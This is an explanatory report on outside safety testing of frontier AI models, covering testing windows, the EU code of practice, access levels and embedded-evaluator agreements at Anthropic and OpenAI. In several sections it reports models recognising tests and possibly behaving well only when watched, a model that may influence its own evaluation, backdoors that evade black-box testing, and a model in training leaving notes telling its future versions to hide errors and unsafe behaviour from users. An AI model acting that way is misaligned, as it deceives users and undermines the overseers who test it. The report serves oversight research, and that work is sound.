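Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, so no supplier can cut off a firm that already has a copy. If a similar open model arrives within four months, a firm denied access to a closed model faces a temporary disadvantage, provided it can afford the chips to run the open one.

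The estimate compares public models, so any internal use before release adds to the gap. If a developer uses a model for three months before release and an open equivalent follows four months after release, its staff will have had those abilities for seven months before anyone can download them. Holding a model back would also delay open-weight developers who train on the answers of closed models, because they can't begin until it is on sale. Those who make progress independently would keep going, and a developer that held its model back for three months would have used up most of its lead over them before its first sale.

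The lag between closed and open models also varies by task, which an average doesn't show. An open model may match a closed one on benchmarks but do worse on long or unusual work, and a coding tool needs a model that does well on its customers' code. Rival closed models often end a developer's exclusivity sooner than open ones do. GPT-6.2 Astra followed Fable 5.2 by eight days, so a firm that lost access to one could have bought access to the other.

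The lag could grow if fewer companies publish their weights. In Qi's model, a trailing firm may give its model away to weaken the leader's hold on customers, especially if it earns its money elsewhere. Qi explains Meta's release of its Llama models this way. The firm has less reason to do this as it catches up and can sell its model instead. Alibaba, for example, launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights. TecAdmin calls it the cheapest frontier-class model of that month. Outsiders still get a cheaper alternative, but the supplier can withdraw it.

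### What competition law requires

In the United States and the European Union, a company can usually refuse to supply a customer unless the company has great market power. The US Supreme Court stated the general freedom to choose one's customers in *Colgate* (1919). *Aspen Skiing* (1985) is an exception. A company that ran three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and would not sell that rival lift tickets even at full price. The Court upheld the verdict against the company, partly because the company had given up profitable sales to hurt a smaller competitor. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

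The Cursor dispute has some of the same features. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and was still selling its models to other companies when it gave notice. But SpaceX would have had to show that OpenAI had monopoly power, or was close to getting it, while Anthropic, Google and SpaceX itself sold competing models. OpenAI could also have defended itself by pointing to the earlier breaches of contract.

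Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. In *Bronner* (1998), the Court of Justice set a strict test for refusals to supply. The customer must show that it can't do without the product, that the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the customer, and that there is no objective justification. A dominant company is in a weaker legal position if it cuts off an existing customer in order to compete with it, as the Court found in *Commercial Solvents* (1974).

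The Court relaxed the *Bronner* test in 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto. The app's maker did not have to prove that access was indispensable, because Google had built the platform for outside apps to use. A customer could argue that a developer's programming interface is similar, because it exists to let other companies build on the model. The customer would still have to prove first that the developer is dominant.

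EU and US competition law differ more on favouring partners. Article 102 forbids a dominant company from putting some trading partners at a competitive disadvantage by giving them worse terms for equivalent transactions. An unexplained three-month wait might count as worse terms. US law has no equally broad rule. The Robinson-Patman Act restricts price differences between buyers of goods, so it does not readily apply to early access to an online service. However, US courts can strike down an exclusive contract that shuts rivals out of much of a market.

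Any such case is complicated because a developer can often give a good safety reason for treating customers differently. For example, a security firm that has passed vetting is in a different position from one that hasn't. A court would have to decide whether the developer applied its safety conditions to everyone or mainly to its competitors.

The EU also has rules that help customers change cloud suppliers. Since September 2025, customers have been able to leave on two months' notice and move their data and other assets within 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that nobody has ruled on whether access to a model counts as a cloud service under these rules. The rules also don't protect a customer whose supplier wants to end the relationship.

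Neither Reuters nor Constantin mentions any action by a competition authority in the Cursor dispute, which the companies settled between themselves. A ruling would probably have come too late to help, since the Aspen case took about six years from the first complaint to the Supreme Court's decision, while OpenAI and SpaceX had a new agreement within 14 weeks. For now, a firm that builds on another company's model depends mostly on its contract for protection. Cursor's custom agreement gave it about 11 weeks' notice, while Windsurf had less than a week.

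## How long outside testers have before a release

Pressure to launch also limits the time for outside testing. Outside testers can begin only when the developer gives them a version of the model, and the developer usually wants their results before the launch. Since late 2024, most testing windows of publicly known length have lasted between three working days and three weeks.

The developer also decides whether outside testers get any time before a release. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that "there's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts." The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, takes a similar view in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes outside assessments as something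 member firms use "where appropriate" to complement the work of internal teams.

### Twenty working days of testing

The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 working days as suitable for most evaluations. The following schedule is only an illustration of how a small team might spend them.

In the first two days, the team connects to the model, usually through an API, and checks which checkpoint it has been given, whether the safety filters are on, and how many requests it can send per hour.

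Until about day 6, outside testers adapt their tests, because tasks that were hard for earlier models may be too easy for the new one. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. Testers then have to write harder tasks and check that each one can be solved.

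The team spends the next four days on elicitation, trying different prompts, tools and scaffolds (programs that organise a model's work) until the results stop improving. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. A tester without time to build a better scaffold would have reported less than half that performance.

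The main runs take up days 11 to 14, and evaluators need many of them to catch rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 10% for 100 runs and 95% for 3,000. If each run takes an hour, 3,000 runs take 60 hours with 50 copies of the model in parallel. With only 10 copies they take 300 hours, or 12.5 days, so under a low rate limit the runs can use up most of a testing window.

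On days 15 to 17, the evaluators read transcripts of what the model wrote and did. A low score may come from a software bug or a refusal rather than a lack of ability, and a high score may come from cheating. If they find such a problem, they have to fix the test and run it again.

Outside testers also ask the developer whether its own results agree with theirs. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The testers spend the remaining days writing their report, while the developer checks the draft for confidential material.

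Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design or adapt tests, build scaffolds or repeat failed runs. Evaluators instead rely on public benchmarks, existing prompts and basic attempts to get past the safeguards. A one-week evaluation may therefore consist of connecting to the model, running existing tests and writing a short report.

A short test is least reliable when it finds nothing. If a team finds no sign of a dangerous ability in a week, either the model lacks the ability or the team did not have time to bring it out. An ability that the team confirms is real however quickly it was found. Short tests can also exaggerate a danger when testers don't have time to repeat a surprising run.

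More staff would help with only some of the work. Many people can attack a model's safeguards at once, but a task that takes a model two days to complete takes two days to test, regardless of staffing. A three-day window then leaves time for one round of runs, but not for correcting and repeating them. Evaluators will face this problem more often as models work on their own for longer.

### The windows on record

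Developers do not report testing windows consistently. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the periods that developers and evaluators have published. Chen drafted the list with Claude Opus 4.6, made spot checks and corrections, and advises readers who need verified information to consult the original documents. The list's dates and durations are mostly consistent with each other, but it credits Stein and colleagues with a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appears word for word in the paper by Charnock and colleagues.

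The table uses Chen's list, which ends with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The last column converts the periods into weekdays, ignoring public holidays. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Documented window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 9 |
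| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week | About 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release | About 15 |
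| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access from 7 days before launch | At most 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6, if these were calendar days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | About 5 |
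| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | About 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April, with two checkpoints | 6 |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini agree if OpenAI counted working days. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. First access came 20 weekdays before release, but METR's evaluation took only three weeks, and it is unclear whether its access continued until the launch.

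Some earlier windows were longer. GPT-4o's outside testers had about two and a half months with the model before its launch in May 2024, and Google gave testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro "a number of weeks". But the GPT-4o testers worked on unfinished snapshots, so their work is hard to compare with a week of structured tests on a nearly finished model. Many evaluations also have no published duration. The list shows that several of the best-known evaluators have had to work in days rather than weeks, but it can't show that windows have become shorter across the industry.

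*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a review on LessWrong, calls the few days that outside testers get "not enough time" and notes that Anthropic was releasing a new model every month or two. At that pace, a 20-day evaluation would take up between half and nearly all of the time between releases.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight weekdays to test the second checkpoint. According to Chen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than these dates suggest.

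Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop. It therefore decided "to not provide any formal assessment" of the model at that stage, according to the system card Chen quotes.

New experiments were probably needed because of evaluation awareness. When Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it had already raised the concern that the model's low rate of deception was due to the model recognising the tests. Anthropic's analysis of Opus 4.6, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, suggested that this model too could often tell a test from real use, even when it didn't say so. Evaluators then can't rely on the model's written reasoning to show whether it is behaving well only because it is being tested. They have to build more realistic scenarios or find another way to check, and few teams could do that in eight days.

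Apollo avoided vouching for a model it had not properly tested, but its refusal did not delay the launch. By 10 February, five days after the release, Anthropic had published a separate report on sabotage risk. According to METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic cited external testing as part of the evidence for its claim that it had found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model. A formal assessment from Apollo could have strengthened or weakened that evidence.

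Anthropic's own staff were also short of time. They used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way, though it did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It also warned that teams under time pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Outside testers with their own software would be a useful check, if they had enough time to run it.

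### When the model changes during the test

An evaluator may test an earlier snapshot of a model than the one the public gets. When Anthropic compared several snapshots of Opus 4.6, some did better in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while others did better in cyber or autonomy tests. So the company based its capability assessment on the highest score any snapshot achieved. An outside team that receives only one snapshot can't take this precaution.

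Test results can become outdated if the developer trains the model for even a few more days. Suppose evaluators report on Monday that a model stops halfway through a simulated cyberattack. The developer then trains it to be more persistent, and the version it releases on Friday finishes the attack. The evaluators' result was correct, but it doesn't apply to the released version. Conversely, a developer may fix a flaw after the evaluators have reported it. Adding a filter or a tool can also change what users can do with the model, even if the model itself stays the same.

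Taking the highest score from any snapshot is a reasonable precaution when testing abilities, as long as the final version isn't much stronger than the snapshots. It does not work for honesty or obedience, because a model that follows instructions in one snapshot may stop doing so after further training. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a regression of this kind.

An evaluator who gets a new checkpoint late in the testing window has to choose between repeating the whole evaluation, repeating a small part of it, and reporting on the old version. SecureBio had to cover two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days. METR had seven days with a GPT-4.5 checkpoint that was older than the released model. Readers can interpret such results only if the report identifies the version tested and explains how it differs from the released model.

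### The EU Code and AEF-1

The European Commission released its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, coincidentally the same day METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act.

Developers that follow the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must give evaluators enough time to design or adapt, debug and run their tests, and to analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Its specified systemic risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The requirement covers a developer's internal teams, and a separate appendix extends it to independent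 external evaluators.

The 20 days are therefore an example rather than a strict minimum, although Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the code requires them. A developer could argue that a familiar test of a modest risk needs less time, but that argument is much harder to make for a new flagship model that nobody outside the company has tested.

Evaluators must also have suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, its activations, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineering help to find bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. A developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. Without this rule, a developer could learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

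A developer can skip the external evaluation in two situations, one of which is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through it. To qualify, the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the older model's, apart from small increases that add no material risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no change that would materially increase the risk. A flagship that is clearly more capable than its predecessor would rarely qualify.

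The other case is when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It then has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If the evaluation also took 20 business days, the call and evaluation together would take eight weeks, so the search has to begin well before the model is finished.

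The code also counts an evaluator as independent only if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. More than 70 experts took part in the Microsoft AI Red Team's work on GPT-5, which lasted several weeks. But Chen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent third party.

None of the five models listed after GPT-5 had a documented testing window longer than two weeks. For Opus 4.6, the UK institute had 15% of the four weeks suggested in the code. These short windows suggest that the code had not yet made four-week tests normal practice. They don't prove that anyone broke the code, since its wording allows shorter periods and other evaluators may have had more time.

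Evaluators also have their own standard, AEF-1, which Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025 to define "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess whatever they are testing, along with relevant information about the system prompt, the training, known weaknesses and the developer's own test results. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

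AEF-1 is close to the EU's position on testing time. According to the passage Chen quotes, evaluators often need at least 20 business days for "substantially novel systems". The restriction to novel systems leaves room for quicker tests of minor updates.

AEF-1 can give evaluators a shared reason to turn down work under poor conditions, but it can't make developers improve those conditions. An evaluator that refuses may lose the access it had. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether an evaluation met the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects that uses AEF-1, relied on visible signs of access and independence because the contract terms were not public.

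### What each level of access supports

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what is appropriate for each kind of test. To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels based on published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts.

Black-box access, the lowest level, lets evaluators send requests to the model and read its responses. Grey-box access also lets them see or change some of the model's internal workings. White-box access adds the full activations and the gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the model's output.

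| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they are told | Time | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its reasoning, try checkpoints and helpful-only versions, switch filters on and off | The system prompt, the safeguards, and an outline of training topics and internal results | At least 20 business days | Whether it has obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on their own data, adjust how it chooses words, and see word probabilities and filter responses | Also tool settings and the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of its strongest abilities, and of how well safeguards resist attack |
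| AL3 | Also examine activations and gradients, fine-tune it with their own training objective, and test the filters directly | Also detailed training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of risk, including signs of hidden abilities, and whether the developer's safety claims hold up |

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps, when the decision to release depends on the results.

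Deeper access can save time, for example by letting testers see the probabilities a model assigns to words. Suppose a model would choose a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A black-box tester who asks 100 times gets an estimate with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A grey-box tester can read the probability directly after asking once. This works best for short answers. In a task with thousands of steps, the evaluator still has to run the model through it many times.

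More access can't fully make up for a short testing period. Evaluators with only a week may not have time to read the internal reports they receive, let alone plan experiments around them. Extra time doesn't remove the limits of black-box testing, either. A backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) can go undetected through thousands of ordinary requests, though an evaluator with white-box access might find it.

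All three levels assume at least 20 business days. Every evaluation in the table of windows therefore gave testers too little time to meet AL1, whatever access they had, except possibly METR's evaluation of GPT-5, if its access continued until the model's release. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already offer AL2 safely. They knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They acknowledged relying on public information, so actual access may have been better than it looked.

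### Why windows are short, and how to lengthen them

Developers have reasons to keep testing short. A longer test can delay a launch, and staff have to supervise the evaluators and answer their questions. More outside access also creates more opportunities for leaks. Evaluators who see word probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's design, and those who test several companies' models may carry knowledge from one company to another. A helpful-only version could help criminals if it leaked.

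The risk of leaks is a better argument against deep access than against long access. A tester who can fine-tune a model for a week may learn more secrets than one who can only query it for a month. Developers can keep the weights on their own computers, log what evaluators do and close their accounts on an agreed date. These precautions work as well in a four-week test as in a one-week test, although they take staff time to set up. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers use standard terms and appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators, to reduce the time spent negotiating each test.

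Late changes to the model are a more serious obstacle. If a developer is still training a model a few days before launch, giving testers 20 business days with the final version would delay the release by almost a month. Few companies in close competition would accept that delay voluntarily.

A developer can avoid most of the delay by giving evaluators an earlier checkpoint. Evaluators could spend three weeks adapting their tests and building scaffolds with it, then one week repeating the most important runs on the final model, so the launch would wait one week instead of four. The developer would have to tell the evaluators what had changed since the checkpoint, and give them more time if the final model behaved very differently.

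A developer that uses a model internally for months has even less reason to leave outside testing until the end. Anthropic's Model 2 went unreleased for months after its training, which was enough time for three consecutive 20-day evaluations.

Developers could also separate testing from launches and have outsiders examine their strongest model on a fixed calendar, such as once a quarter. Marketing plans could then no longer shorten the test, and the evaluators would see models that the company never sells. But a company that releases a model every month or two would launch some of them between tests. Those models would still need a shorter check before release that builds on the last full evaluation. Evaluators would also need to know which internal model is the strongest, which is easier for people inside the company to determine.

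*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights in advance, partly because a developer might otherwise restrict access during a review or prevent evaluators from following up on a worrying result. For any of these arrangements, the contract could guarantee evaluators a minimum number of days with each new checkpoint and allow them to publish the date they received the model, the version they tested and the planned tests they had to leave out.

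## Evaluators working inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for a period both sides agree on in advance, whether or not a launch is due. They can therefore study models that the company is still training, uses only internally or may never sell.

They can also see how the company works. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), much of the risk depends on things such as whether monitors cover every internal use and what staff do when an alarm goes off. A test of the last checkpoint before a launch can't show either.

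OpenAI's research on GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates why training records matter. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, the model began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester who receives only the finished model may notice that it hides errors, but can't see when this behaviour began or which rewards encouraged it.

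### METR's first round with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR tried assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in an exercise designed to be repeated at intervals, regardless of product releases. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR assessed each company as a whole and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

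METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more independence than some of its earlier agreements, which had required a company's approval.

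The terms still protected the companies. A company could leave the exercise silently and for any reason before it approved any disclosure, so readers can't rule out that another company took part and withdrew after seeing its results. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

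METR also acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. Each of these decisions may have been reasonable, but they all favoured the companies.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next inquiry inside a developer followed an accident. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate on its premises. They had two days at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six, according to Mother Jones. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

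Three people on site for six days could do at most 18 days of work between them. The team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The team still published its findings in August, within weeks of the break-in, so even brief access can give the public an outside account of an incident. OpenAI decided when the investigators could come and how long they could stay.

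### The September pledges and Anthropic's programme

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to pace frontier development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. He committed Anthropic to that step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

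Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. It may still do honest work, but a harsh report could put a much larger business relationship at risk.

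METR does not have this conflict. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees laptops, desks and internal tools. Their access is roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, the company also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

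Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. These terms are considerably narrower than those of METR's separate study of research speed, in which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. However, Anthropic decides what belongs in each category, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. For example, if a monitor failed because of a model's design, Anthropic could classify the explanation as a detail of architecture and require METR to redact it.

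METR's agreement is at the highest of three levels. At the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. In October, METR was the only evaluator at the highest level, so Accenture apparently had less access despite being named first.

Six people may be too few, whatever their access. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects METR's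 team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Deeper access gives the team more to read, which makes the problem worse unless the team grows.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and described them partly as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord of September. It gave each organisation a separate, limited task. The table compares them with METR's agreement at Anthropic. A dash marks a detail that is unclear from the coverage.

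| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 | – | – | – |
| Length | – | 4 months | 6 weeks from early December | – | – |
| Models | Anthropic's models in general | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Checkpoints from one large training run | Models during training |
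| Staff they may interview | Employees, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Employees authorised by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest others | Researchers approved by OpenAI | – | – |
| Internal messages | – | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| What the company may redact | Material in agreed categories | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
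| Publication | METR's own assessments, without a veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only | Findings after redaction | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has the broadest of the four tasks. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into subversion, meaning attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. Apollo will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The work will occupy six people for four months, or about 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry.

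METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and read monitoring records. The agreement for a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors is only preliminary.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, and will use its methods to monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the extra help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

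Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, under conditions that *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and can reject individual members of the team. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee, which can delay a release, will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

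However, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This removes much of the public benefit of testing on a regular schedule, since the public has no other way to learn about these models. OpenAI's release decisions therefore affect what Transluce may report. If Transluce found a serious fault in a model and OpenAI then shelved the model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the finding would stay private, even if the next model inherited the fault.

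### Whether the access is "employee-like"

Many outside researchers said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report something about a manager is unlikely to accept that condition.

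Mowshowitz adds that none of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, an evaluator could find that a monitor works well in tests without learning that a team had switched it off to meet a deadline. Transluce agrees with the critics about its own access, which it wrote "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

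OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations currently have no standards. It expects to deepen the relationships and use what it learns to help establish good practice. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can seek formal statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

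Starting with a small pilot is sensible when outsiders will see secrets worth billions of dollars. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so much less than it had promised. Altman knew in September that no standards existed, and a company doesn't need an industry standard to know what its own employees can see. A month before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had agreed to much broader access without such a standard.

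### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and leaves open whether this justified the dismissals. A company that lets outsiders see confidential systems has good reason to insist that its staff follow its rules on sharing information.

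All three researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's commitment and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. In his last week at the company, Mikita Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", given that Altman had already promised employee-like access. He wrote that nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators on the Hugging Face inquiry, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly.

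Transluce describes its access in the same way as the former employees do, which supports their main point. This support matters because people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. Korbak's claim about OpenAI's motives is harder to check, and OpenAI says it intends to widen access.

Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three employees shared, with whom and under which rules. Fair or not, the dismissals may make other employees afraid to mention problems to evaluators, because they know that three colleagues who worked with evaluators lost their jobs. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a clear list of what staff may tell the embedded teams.

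### Measured against METR's proposal

"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, since an accountant and a researcher at the same company have very different access. METR proposed a more precise standard in October 2026, in a plan for assessing the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones), including training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted to survey misalignment broadly and, as Mowshowitz notes, to analyse internal incidents.

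Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to this. It compares METR's access with that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, who study similar questions, and it allows METR to publish its own assessments of incidents and safety practices. The main doubts are whether six people can use that access well and how Anthropic will apply its redaction categories.

OpenAI's agreement with METR meets less of the proposal. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreement's scope is "less expansive" than METR's plan. METR can investigate one training run in depth, but this first phase would not cover a problem that appeared in a different run or only after staff began using a model. This gap matters in practice because OpenAI withdrew one of its models in 2026 over failures that appeared during internal use.

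Apollo's agreement covers some of what METR's leaves out. Apollo may see relevant code, datasets, records of reinforcement learning runs and the rewards models received. But UA.News reports that this access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. An employee who found something odd in one model could check an older model for the same behavior, while Apollo might first need permission.

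### When the evidence is missing

Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". Its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

This right is most useful when Apollo finds something wrong. If Apollo concludes that a training run encouraged subversion and OpenAI removes the transcripts that prove it, the conclusion still appears, since OpenAI agreed not to seek redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Customers, journalists and regulators can then demand an explanation. If Apollo finds nothing wrong and OpenAI removes the evidence, the right only tells readers that they can't check the result.

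Under an extra rule, Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for two days, Apollo needs either OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as logs that show the gap. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company control over whether Apollo can publish facts that only employees know, which are often the facts an evaluator goes inside to find.

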